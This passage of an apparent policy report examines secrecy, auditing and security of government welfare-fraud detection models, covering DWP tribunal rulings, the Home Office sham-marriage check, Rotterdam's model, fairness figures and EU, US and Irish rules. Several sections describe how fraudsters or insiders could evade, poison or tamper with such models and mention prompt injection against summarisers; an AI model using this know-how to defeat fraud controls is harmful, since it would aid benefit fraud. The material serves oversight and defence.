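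The Commissioner argued that DWP's assessment deserved significant weight, but the tribunal declined to give it any. It also criticised the documents for describing risks poorly and mixing up dangers to claimants' data with dangers to DWP's systems. This mixing helped DWP, because the tribunal thought the two kinds of material were so entangled that separating them would leave nothing meaningful to publish.

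### Combining small disclosures

Lawyers use the term "mosaic effect" for the way information that looks harmless by itself can become useful when someone combines it with other facts. For example, the date of an impact assessment reveals nothing about a project by itself, but together with a description of the project, it may show whether the project is still running and what software it uses. An attacker could then look up known flaws in that software.

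The First-tier Tribunal accepted this argument and added that a court should not assume that the person combining the facts will obey the law. A criminal may combine the published documents with stolen or leaked ones.

DWP also argued that releasing these assessments would encourage requests for similar ones, so the tribunal should consider the effect of future disclosures too. The tribunal refused because it can judge a later request when someone makes it, in light of what is already public by then. This limit is important because without it, an agency could refuse any request by imagining enough later ones.

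DWP also kept no register of what it had already released under the Act. Without one, an agency can't easily tell whether the next document, combined with earlier releases, would reveal enough to help criminals, or whether most of its contents are already public.

### Why the department won

The tribunal found strong public interests on both sides. Taxpayers share the high cost of fraud, but if criminals steal a claimant's data, much of the loss falls on that person, who may be especially vulnerable to scams or to an interruption in payments. Other organisations might also become less willing to share data with DWP. In favour of disclosure, people need to be able to scrutinise profiling and machine learning. DWP relied on a published privacy charter to explain its use of data, but the tribunal found the charter inadequate in some respects, which strengthened Hurfurt's argument.

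The tribunal upheld the redactions largely because most of the redacted text did not concern automated decisions, AI or bias, so releasing it would have done little to improve public understanding of those subjects. It also noted that a member of staff examines flagged cases and that regulators and auditors already oversee DWP.

The ruling is weak evidence that publishing a fraud model helps criminals. Hurfurt asked for documents about the models, not for their code or weights, and DWP had already released most of the assessment that covered the advances model. The tribunal also had to judge the public interest as it stood on 5 May 2022, when DWP first refused, so it could not consider anything the department had learned or published since. It said its decision would set no precedent for other requests.

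One of the tribunal's reasons, that DWP did not process data with reference to protected characteristics such as age or disability, looks doubtful. A model can treat groups differently without using those characteristics directly. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's own analysis later found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

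### Secret criteria for sham marriages

The Home Office uses an automated check to identify proposed marriages that may be shams, in which a couple with no genuine relationship marry to get around immigration controls. Couples who fail it face an investigation. Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked about the system in 2020. Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, told the First-tier Tribunal in evidence that couples failed 20% to 25% of the time if one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 10% for Indian partners and 15% for Pakistani partners.

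Three of the check's eight criteria became public: how the couple behaved in front of the registrar, how often they had travelled together, and the difference between their ages. The Home Office disclosed the age criterion because it might indirectly discriminate, and the public had an interest in knowing how the department justified that. It kept the other five secret, arguing that organised criminals could use them to coach couples.

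Public Law Project's other expert, the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns, explained that outsiders can look for discrimination without the model's weights if they have a list of its inputs or its results for different groups. Tomlinson added that people can't change some characteristics, that changing others may take too much effort, and that gaming a system usually requires knowing how it combines its inputs. He wanted the tribunal to consider each criterion separately when assessing the risk of release.

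The tribunal rejected the appeal, and Judge Zachary Citron dismissed a further appeal to the Upper Tribunal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). The charity pointed out that nobody had shown evidence of couples changing their behaviour after the three criteria became public. Citron held that the earlier tribunal could reasonably predict such behaviour without a past example. Citron also thought the experts had paid too little attention to dishonesty, including criminal groups' ability to choose couples who would trigger fewer of the criteria.

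Tomlinson's argument is stronger for an individual than for an organiser who can choose among many people. Nobody can change their age, but a gang that arranges dozens of marriages can easily pair people of similar ages. A benefits gang could choose among stolen identities in the same way.

Citron had to decide only whether the earlier tribunal had made a legal error, not whether disclosure would have helped criminals. That tribunal, unlike the one in Hurfurt's case, had given weight to the department's expertise, and Citron saw nothing wrong with that. There had also been little time for evidence to appear, because the Home Office agreed to release two of the three criteria only a few months before the first hearing in January 2023. The department could investigate the effect of that release by checking whether couples who fail a later investigation now report more shared travel than similar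 couples did before it.

### The Commissioner's decisions and the cost limit

In August 2023, someone asked DWP for information on its machine-learning models for detecting Universal Credit fraud, including equality analyses. The Information Commissioner's staff viewed a sample on site, but DWP kept asking for more time. ICO's *Information notice* (2024) gave the department 30 days to justify its use of section 31 or risk contempt of court proceedings. DWP then released more material, and in July 2024 the Commissioner ruled that it could withhold the rest, according to ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). He also found that DWP had missed the statutory deadline for the extra disclosure.

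DWP previously refused to publish its fairness results in case they "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Yet in August 2024 it released a partly redacted fairness analysis to a requester, and in July 2025 it published a fuller assessment. IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, drew on that assessment when examining how the model affected them. DWP's fear seems to have been exaggerated, or at least outweighed by the benefits of publishing.

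By contrast, the department has become more secretive about its fraud investigations. In 2024, it removed its guide for fraud investigators from the government's website. ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Commissioner allowed the department to withhold internal guidance on fraud investigations.

A department can refuse a request because it would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A man named Lotz asked how DWP chose when to move people from older benefits to Universal Credit. The department and the Commissioner both said that no further information existed. Under questioning from the tribunal, DWP admitted that three teams held the selection code and criteria between them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*. DWP had already spent more than 24 hours finding out what it held, and estimated that extracting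 the code would take another 70. The tribunal allowed the refusal in July 2026, seven months after the move to Universal Credit had finished.

A department could avoid much of this work by keeping a plain description of each algorithm alongside its code. Otherwise, poor record-keeping can hide a system as effectively as section 31, even unintentionally.

### The Edinburgh study of 51 requests

To see how much a patient outsider could learn, Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, collected 51 requests that people had sent DWP since 2018 about automated fraud detection. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information for the other four. The University of Edinburgh researchers found the requests on WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website, so their collection leaves out requests sent by other routes.

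The requests produced 44 internal documents. From these and DWP's replies, Currie and Spring learned of at least five models. One scores requests for advances. The others look for undeclared partners, false earnings, housing fraud and hidden savings, and were still in trials when people asked about them. The researchers also identified several data sources, including the Land Registry, the Student Loans Company and the driver licensing agency. They did not find any model's weights or threshold.

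DWP had worried that criminals would combine its disclosures in this way. The study shows that anyone with a search engine and a few months could do it and get a fairly good picture of where DWP looks for fraud. That would help criminals decide which parts of a claim to prepare most carefully, but it wouldn't show them how to get a particular claim past the model.

The study found that DWP applied the exemption inconsistently. Two people asked for the impact assessment of the advances model and received nothing, while two others obtained it by complaining to the Commissioner. DWP later gave a third successful requester a much less redacted copy. Because a release under the Act is a release to the whole world, refusing the same document to a later requester protects nothing. The refusal doesn't stop a persistent criminal from reading it, but an honest claimant who accepts the refusal may never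 know that it is available.

### SyRI and Rotterdam

The Dutch government's secrecy counted against it in court. SyRI was a system that combined data from several agencies to look for signs of welfare fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found too few safeguards and a serious lack of transparency about how SyRI worked, according to JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. (Currie and Spring attribute the ruling to SyRI's targeting of immigrants, but the legal ground was privacy.)

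The Dutch state had also argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. The outcomes differed largely because of who had to justify what. Hurfurt wanted particular pages, and the ruling did not affect whether DWP could keep using its models. In The Hague, the state had to justify an intrusion into people's private lives, and the court couldn't confirm that the safeguards were adequate because the state would not reveal how the system worked. An agency that successfully refuses every information request may therefore still lose a case about whether its system is lawful.

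Rotterdam disclosed far more than DWP or the Home Office. It gave its welfare fraud model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, whose reporters could change one detail of an imaginary claimant and see how the risk score changed. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. mySociety's *How access to information can help us understand AI decision making* describes an event where Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse presented the investigation, *Suspicion Machines*. The reporters could not have run this kind of test with only a list of the model's inputs. But Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, before they published their findings, so fraudsters had no live system to exploit.

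### Did anyone exploit the disclosures?

| Disclosure | What it revealed | Reported exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| DWP's impact assessments | The purpose of several models, and some risks and data sources | None |
| The Home Office's three criteria | Couples' behaviour, shared travel and age difference | None |
| DWP's fairness analyses | Which groups the model flags more often | None |
| Rotterdam's model | How each input affects the risk score | None, but the model was no longer in use |

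The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the disclosures were safe, because few attacks on fraud models become public. Loss figures are also inconclusive. DWP estimated annual fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at most £60 million in 2024–25 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Losses did not obviously jump after the disclosures, but the ranges are too wide to rule out a small effect, and DWP was also introducing other controls.

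Trendall's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the secrecy is worth. The advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. If publication made it useless and nothing else changed, DWP would lose less than £1.7 million a year. The loss could be higher, because fraudsters who knew the model no longer worked might submit many more claims. In the first 18 months of online applications, before DWP introduced most of its controls, suspected fraud on advances came to between £98 million and £147 million.

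### What to publish and what to withhold

| Information | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People can't challenge a system they don't know about | Shows criminals which benefits an agency is watching |
| Types of data | Claimants can correct false records | Hints at what the agency checks |
| Error rates | Show how many honest people the model flags | Show fraudsters their chance of success |
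| Fairness tests | Show whether some groups face more checks | Show which identities attract fewer flags |
| Thresholds | Outsiders can judge the balance between missed fraud and false alarms | Fraudsters can stay just below them |
| Exact rules and weights | Outsiders can test the model, as in Rotterdam | Fraudsters can design claims that pass |
| Security controls | Outsiders can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too |

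An agency should usually publish the purpose of a model and the types of data it uses. The tribunal in Hurfurt's case worried that criminals would avoid a benefit if they knew DWP was watching it, but DWP has since named the advances model and described its purpose. The details of data sharing are more sensitive, because if criminals knew that an agency compared bank balances on the first of each month, they could move their savings the day before.

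Error rates would help a fraud group decide whether an attempt was worth the money, but would not show it how to succeed. A group can also estimate its own success rate after a few dozen claims, while honest claimants have no similar way to find out how often the model is wrong. DWP has published a comparison with random checks but refused a request for the error rate. The public would learn much more from a yearly figure for false alarms, which would be of very little use to fraudsters.

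Fairness results can help a gang choose which stolen identities to use. The 2025 assessment found that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, so a gang might prefer the identities of younger people. But it also found that flags on these older claimants were less likely to be correct, and DWP promised to retrain the model. Once DWP retrains it, the old results will be a less reliable guide for the gang.

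The case for secrecy is stronger for thresholds, exact rules and security controls because they show an attacker what to do next. The theoretical findings that secrecy can backfire mostly concern rules already designed to withstand gaming, and there is no public evidence that DWP's model was designed that way. The strongest argument for releasing exact rules is that outsiders can find faults the agency has missed. An agency could allow some of this scrutiny by releasing models it no longer uses, as long as their replacements do not rely on the same patterns. It can't use the Freedom of Information Act to share a live model only with trusted researchers, because the Act doesn't allow conditions on a release.

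Secrecy about how humans check a model's output is harder to defend. The legal group Foxglove spent three years preparing a possible challenge over disabled claimants, then dropped it after learning about safeguards such as hiding the risk score from caseworkers. DWP now describes these safeguards publicly. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* argues that the department should have published these facts before it introduced the model. Earlier publication might have saved both sides much of those three years.

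The department's transparency record still withholds 17 fields under section 31, including the model's name, its version and the amount of data used to develop it. Some of these would probably help an attacker, but the amount of data seems unlikely to. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Trendall that nobody can formally complain about redactions in these records, so departments risk "marking their own homework". Someone could request the same details under the Act, which provides a right of appeal, but Hurfurt's appeal alone took nearly three years.

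## Audits and surveys of how public bodies check their AI

Auditors have legal access to a department's files and staff, so they can learn more about a fraud model than most people who send information requests. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which checks public spending for Parliament, examined DWP's advances model in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The NAO asked whether DWP had reduced overpayments as much as it expected and was ready to reduce them further. It therefore discussed the model's value and fairness at length, but did not test whether someone could fool the model.

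### Savings of £4.4 million

DWP has used the model since May 2022 and estimates that the model had saved £4.4 million by March 2025. The department could not tell the auditors what the model cost because it cannot separate this cost from its other spending on data analytics. Over the same three years, all of DWP's work against fraud and error saved an estimated £4.5 billion, about a thousand times as much.

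The small figure doesn't prove the model is weak. Advances are small loans, and DWP counts only the requests that an employee refused after the model flagged them. If the model deters a fraud group, the figure doesn't include that saving. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP's most senior official credits the department's controls as a whole with indirectly preventing far more fraud than the model caught (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

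In DWP's fairness assessment, the model's advantage over random selection is 2.9 times, which DWP rounds to three. That figure is the share of high-risk requests that employees found fraudulent, divided by the share in a random sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP probably means that it sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all the requests. The phrase can't mean that half the sample came from each group, because the sample's fraud rate would then be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, and the ratio could never be more than 2.

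The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the underlying rate of fraud. Suppose the model scores a million requests a year, roughly Big Brother Watch's figure, and leads to about 2,300 refusals a year, as Schofield's total of 7,000 over three years implies. The table shows what a ratio of 2.9 would then mean at different rates of fraud.

| Share of all requests that are false | Share of false requests the model catches | Requests flagged each year | Share of flags that are correct |
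|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 160,000 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 23% | 80,000 | 3% |
| 3% | 8% | 27,000 | 9% |

The model could be catching almost half of the false requests or less than a tenth. DWP must have an estimate that would narrow this range, because it needed the fraud rate in the random sample to calculate the ratio.

Yet Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the level from its wider fraud statistics, which put fraud on advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. This can be consistent with DWP having a control sample, which may be too small for a precise estimate or may leave out requests that other controls stop first. But such a wide range is of little use for noticing an attack, because a group could double its takings from £5 million to £10 million without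 moving the total outside it.

### Why a fall in detected fraud can be bad news

Suppose the example scheme, which caught 8,000 of its 10,000 false claims, catches only 4,000 the next year. The table shows that a halving of fraud, a weaker model or successful evasion could each produce that number, assuming the scheme still receives a million claims and flags 5% of the honest ones.

| What happened | False claims caught | False claims missed | False claims expected in 10,000 unflagged claims checked at random |
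|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8,000 | 2,000 | 21 |
| Fraud halved | 4,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| The model became less accurate | 4,000 | 6,000 | 63 |
| Fraudsters learned to evade it | 4,000 | 6,000 | 63 |

An agency that investigates only flagged claims sees only the numbers in the first column, and might cut the fraud team's budget while losses are tripling. It can detect the difference by also investigating a random control sample of claims.

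The sample can't separate the last two rows. Staff could start by running the current model on a stored set of old claims with known outcomes. If it misses claims it used to catch, the model has changed, perhaps because of a bad update or tampering. If it still catches them, new claims probably look different from old ones. An innocent cause, such as a change in the job market, would tend to affect many kinds of claim. Evasion is more likely to produce a cluster of missed claims that share a phone number or have scores just below the threshold.

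Random checks also count only the fraud that a reviewer recognises. The London gang's forged packs might have passed many of them.

DWP does have a formal sampling programme for whole benefits. It covered benefits that made up 91% of spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending on the benefit to 8.5%. This is much better evidence of a real improvement than a fall in flagged claims would be. However, most of the drop came from less fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people declaring too little income. The report doesn't mention the advances model, and its figures can't show whether the model contributed.

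Ministers sometimes use the broad figures to answer narrower questions. In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were correct, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to a caseworker rather than an investigator. But the minister gave no figures for those requests either, and instead cited a fall in overall benefit fraud to 2.2%.

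### When targeted checks find less than random ones

A comparison with random selection is useful only if both figures measure the same thing. DWP's Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes, shows what can go wrong. It had covered 1.15 million claims by March 2025. Simple rules select most of the claims to review, based on signs that they are more likely to be wrong.

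In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect. DWP had expected 24%, the same rate it found when it checked claims at random for its annual statistics. DWP told the National Audit Office that the random checks count any error above 10p, whereas the reviews look for large ones. That difference could well explain why the rules appear to have done worse than random selection, but it also means that comparing the two rates can't show whether the targeting works.

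DWP already chooses some of the claims for these reviews at random, to check for new types of error. It could therefore run a fairer test by comparing the money recovered per review in the random and targeted groups, which would show how much the rules add. Such a test has become more pressing because DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Fraudsters may try to evade the new model too, and its flags will affect people who already depend on the payments. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence DWP asks for in a review, and DWP can suspend their benefit if they miss the deadline.

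### Who the advances model flags

DWP measured the advances model's results for several groups. In the table, 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group. A flag counts as correct if an employee then refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
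| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The auditors concluded that the model sends too many people aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. The figure of 49 covers only 0.1% of the requests, since few people of that age can get Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because they were nearly three times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and flags on them were correct little more than half as often.

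DWP judged the results for couples good because both figures are below 1. This is a weak test because flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single people, so honest couples may still face checks that find very little fraud.

Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, DWP could test only age. It couldn't test the others, which include race, sex and disability, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about them. DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of the people concerned. Nationality isn't a protected characteristic in itself, but DWP tested it because it had the data. IMA, the citizens' rights watchdog, visited the department and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, though the model could still pick it up indirectly.

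The missing data matters for security too. If an insider altered the model to flag more disabled people, the attack would harm honest claimants without necessarily costing DWP any money. The fairness analysis might not reveal it, because DWP can't measure disability among the people flagged. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

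DWP promised to retrain the model, and in July 2026 it sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The committee published it in September. The figures in the table predate the letter and describe requests made in 2024–25.

### How a model learns from its own blind spots

DWP feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model, according to the National Audit Office. If an agency reviews only flagged claims, this process can make the model less likely to flag the kinds of fraud it has already missed. For example, a fraud group might switch from new bank accounts to old ones to keep its risk scores low. Its claims then pass without review, and the agency records them as honest. The next model, trained on those records, gives claims with old accounts even lower scores.

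The same process can make unfair treatment worse. DWP's model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags on non-UK nationals were correct 0.97 times as often. Its flags therefore led to 2.2 times as many refusals per request from non-UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97). The record would contain this gap even if false requests were equally common in both groups, because staff checked non-UK nationals more often. A model trained on that record without correction would learn to treat whatever is common among non-UK nationals as a warning sign.

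Random checks can correct this skew. If an agency randomly reviews one in every 100 low-scoring claims, it can count each result 100 times in the training data to represent the claims that nobody checked. DWP's other fraud controls also lead to reviews of some requests that the model scored low, so its record is probably less skewed than in the worst case. But the department withholds its description of the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives the random checks extra weight.

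The extra weight makes the random sample a new target for attackers. If a bribed reviewer approved one false claim in the sample, that approval would influence the next model as much as 100 ordinary mistakes. An agency that uses this method should therefore have a second person check the sampled cases and should hide from reviewers which cases they are.

### When a caseworker would notice

All of these results depend on caseworkers' decisions. DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses payment, which doesn't prove fraud. Flagged claimants have to find extra evidence, so DWP may count an honest person who can't get a letter from a landlord in time as a fraudster, and a convincing forger as honest.

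Research on whether people catch a computer's mistakes is mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answer calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This is unusually good evidence because the errors were real and the staff were doing their normal jobs.

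In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict what criminal defendants would do if released before trial. Even when participants saw an algorithm's risk score, their predictions were worse than the algorithm's, and they were poor at judging how accurate either they or the algorithm had been. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

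The Allegheny staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. That is probably why they did better than Green and Chen's volunteers, who had only a short description of each defendant. A benefits caseworker could likewise notice a suspiciously low score if the claim contained an obvious contradiction, such as a tenancy that began before the building existed. But the faulty scores in Allegheny were accidents, whereas a fraudster who lowers a score on purpose will usually make the paperwork look right too.

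In DWP's system, the caseworker would not notice a manipulated score. If someone lowers the score of a false request, the request normally reaches a caseworker only through the control sample. The caseworker may then spot the fraud but doesn't see the score, so only an analyst who later compares the score with the caseworker's finding will discover the mismatch. If someone raises the scores of honest people, caseworkers will approve most of their requests and probably see nothing odd, because most flags may be wrong anyway. The main clue would be a sudden fall in the share of correct flags.

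Hiding the score from caseworkers is still a good decision. If they could see it, they might refuse more requests just because the score was high, and those refusals would make the model look more accurate than it is. But hiding it means that someone else has to watch the scores.

Caseworkers also need information that the claimant didn't supply. The auditors found that DWP's computer systems don't let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant. At one service centre, staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match a person's records. Inconsistent addresses would also make it harder to spot a gang that uses one address for 19 claims.

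### Twelve replies from Ireland

The NAO looked closely at one department, while Ireland's NCSC-IE tried to get a wider view by surveying public bodies for its 2026 risk assessment. It sent an online questionnaire to 77 people and received 12 replies (16%), eight from government departments and four from agencies. It also interviewed staff from a selection of public bodies.

Nine of the 12 respondents said they had policies on AI and some basic security controls. The other 65 people may have been less prepared, or just busy. The true share across all 77 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 65 could have given the same answer, to 96%, if all of them could. The survey therefore offers 12 accounts of what worries public bodies, but it can't reliably measure the Irish public sector.

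In NCSC-IE's survey, seven respondents planned to try new AI tools within a year, while only three planned to add security controls. Half said some of their users had access to language models run by outside cloud companies. Six said they lacked access to staff with the right skills. Seven named poor data as an obstacle, and seven named data protection. NCSC-IE also reports that few organisations had monitoring designed for AI, but it gives no number.

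That last finding is the most important for security. Ordinary monitoring can detect that an employee opened a file or that a server sent data somewhere, but it may not detect that a chatbot has started giving different answers or that someone has sent a model 1,000 nearly identical claims. A body without monitoring for AI could honestly report no attacks on its models even if some had occurred.

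Staff also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved. Eleven of the 12 respondents were concerned about this, seven of them very concerned. Only two were very concerned about model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model. These priorities seem sensible for organisations whose staff mostly use AI to write and search, but less so for one that uses a model to choose which claims to check. The survey didn't measure how many staff use unapproved tools, and managers would have trouble answering that question because staff have a reason to hide it.

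### Auditors who attack

American auditors have found similar gaps. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported on the AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and water. The assessments all described how the sectors might use AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, which would have required estimating both how likely each kind of harm was and how bad it would be. Without those estimates, the agencies couldn't properly match their defences to the risks. The audit covered whole sectors rather than the agencies' own fraud models, and it reviewed documents but did not test any systems.

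The NAO is taking a similar approach in its next piece of work on DWP, a review of the department's controls against fraud and error that uses Universal Credit as a test case, according to the NAO's 2026 report. DWP has given the auditors a written assessment of those controls, and they are holding joint workshops on the largest causes of loss. This could reveal that a control is missing or too expensive, but it is less likely to reveal that a fraudster can get past a control that everyone at the workshops believes is working.

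Auditors do sometimes attack ordinary computer systems. In an inspection published in January 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior tried to crack staff passwords using equipment that cost less than $15,000. The team cracked 21% of them, many in the first 90 minutes. Many of the passwords met the department's complexity rules, so an audit that checked only those rules would have passed them.

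## Requirements: what public bodies must prove about security

Most rules on the security of government AI require an agency to take certain steps and keep records of them. Very few set a level of resistance to attack that a model must reach. Some rules are law and others are only advice, and the laws differ in whether anyone outside the agency checks the evidence.

### Why a fraud flag is high-risk in Europe

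The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify (European Union, 2024). Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, explains that these uses are listed because the decisions can significantly affect people's livelihoods and fundamental rights.

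The European Commission's position is that a model can be high-risk even if it only picks claims for a person to check. One of its examples closely resembles the example scheme: software looks for signs of fraud in applications for benefits such as sickness pay, and a case handler investigates the ones it flags. The Commission considers this high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exemption. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and a court could read the law differently.

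The rules are more lenient for banks. Point 5(b) makes credit scoring high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, while point 5(a) has no such exemption for benefits.

| Tool in a benefits office | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications that may be fraudulent | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a payment |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
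| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The case handler must still review the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt | Translation does not decide eligibility |
| Chooses which office handles an application | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate the applicant |

This ranking reflects how much a tool affects people's rights, not how easily someone can attack it. The summariser and the translator both read documents from strangers, so they are exposed to prompt injection. The exemption relies on the case handler to notice a manipulated summary, but a handler with a long queue may read only the summary.

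### Article 15 and the new dates

The Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own fraud model is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. They must state the relevant accuracy measurements in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. If the system keeps learning, they must also limit the risk that its own biased results distort what it learns next. NCSC-IE summarises the cybersecurity duty as a requirement that the system resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Under the article, providers must, where appropriate, address threats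 that include data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 sets no minimum score, so it doesn't settle whether the example scheme's performance is appropriate when it catches 80% of false claims and flags 5% of honest ones. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail, but their work is late. The wording also covers outsiders more clearly than insiders. A clerk who misuses a valid password to change the threshold is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", so an agency should guard against misuse by insiders whether or not Article 15 requires it.

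The evidence is mainly technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements. Public bodies that deploy such systems must also assess how the systems affect fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. If an outside company supplies the model, the provider and that company must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the company will give. Breaking this duty can bring a fine.

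A benefits agency certifies its own fraud model, because among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. No independent party has to test whether the model can be fooled before the agency deploys it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through them.

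These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore have over two and a half years longer to comply than one that launches in January 2028. The recital on this grace period refers to design changes but does not mention retraining, so an agency that regularly retrains a model should establish early whether doing so ends the grace period.

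### Federal rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The phrase "principal basis" may leave more room to dispute whether a fraud flag is covered than the Commission's example does.

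For each high-impact system, an agency must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. The impact assessment includes a review by someone in the agency who did not build the system. Agencies had a year to document these steps, and any agency that could not comply had to stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work, but must report waivers to the budget office.

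The memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so most pandemic unemployment fraud happened in systems that these rules would not have covered.

Federal agencies must also follow more technical requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) catalogues protections against threats ranging from hostile attacks to natural disasters. It separates functionality, the strength of a protection, from assurance, the confidence that it works. Inspectors general evaluate agencies' security programmes every year, so the evidence that protections work gets more independent scrutiny than most.

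The catalogue predates widespread government use of AI, and NIST is now writing versions of it for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. (The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language.)

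The predictive version, which NIST (2026) published in outline in January, matters most for a fraud model. The outline links each control to the attacks it addresses and to a stage in the model's life. Its two worked cases are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applications. Screening job applications is quite close to screening benefit claims, because strangers write the input and the agency updates the model from the outcomes.

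The proposed controls include limiting each user's access, recording where components came from, testing for ways to break in, and making sure the system fails safely. Another is to accept input only from trusted sources. A benefits agency can do that with payroll records but not with the claim form, which has to be open to everyone.

The outline also assumes that losing the system would have a "moderate" impact. An agency whose payments keep people housed might reasonably choose the highest impact level and start from a stricter set of controls. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. In late October 2026, the project's page still listed the January outline for predictive models, so agencies must use the control catalogue with only an outline of how to apply it to AI.

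### Britain's voluntary code and compulsory reviews

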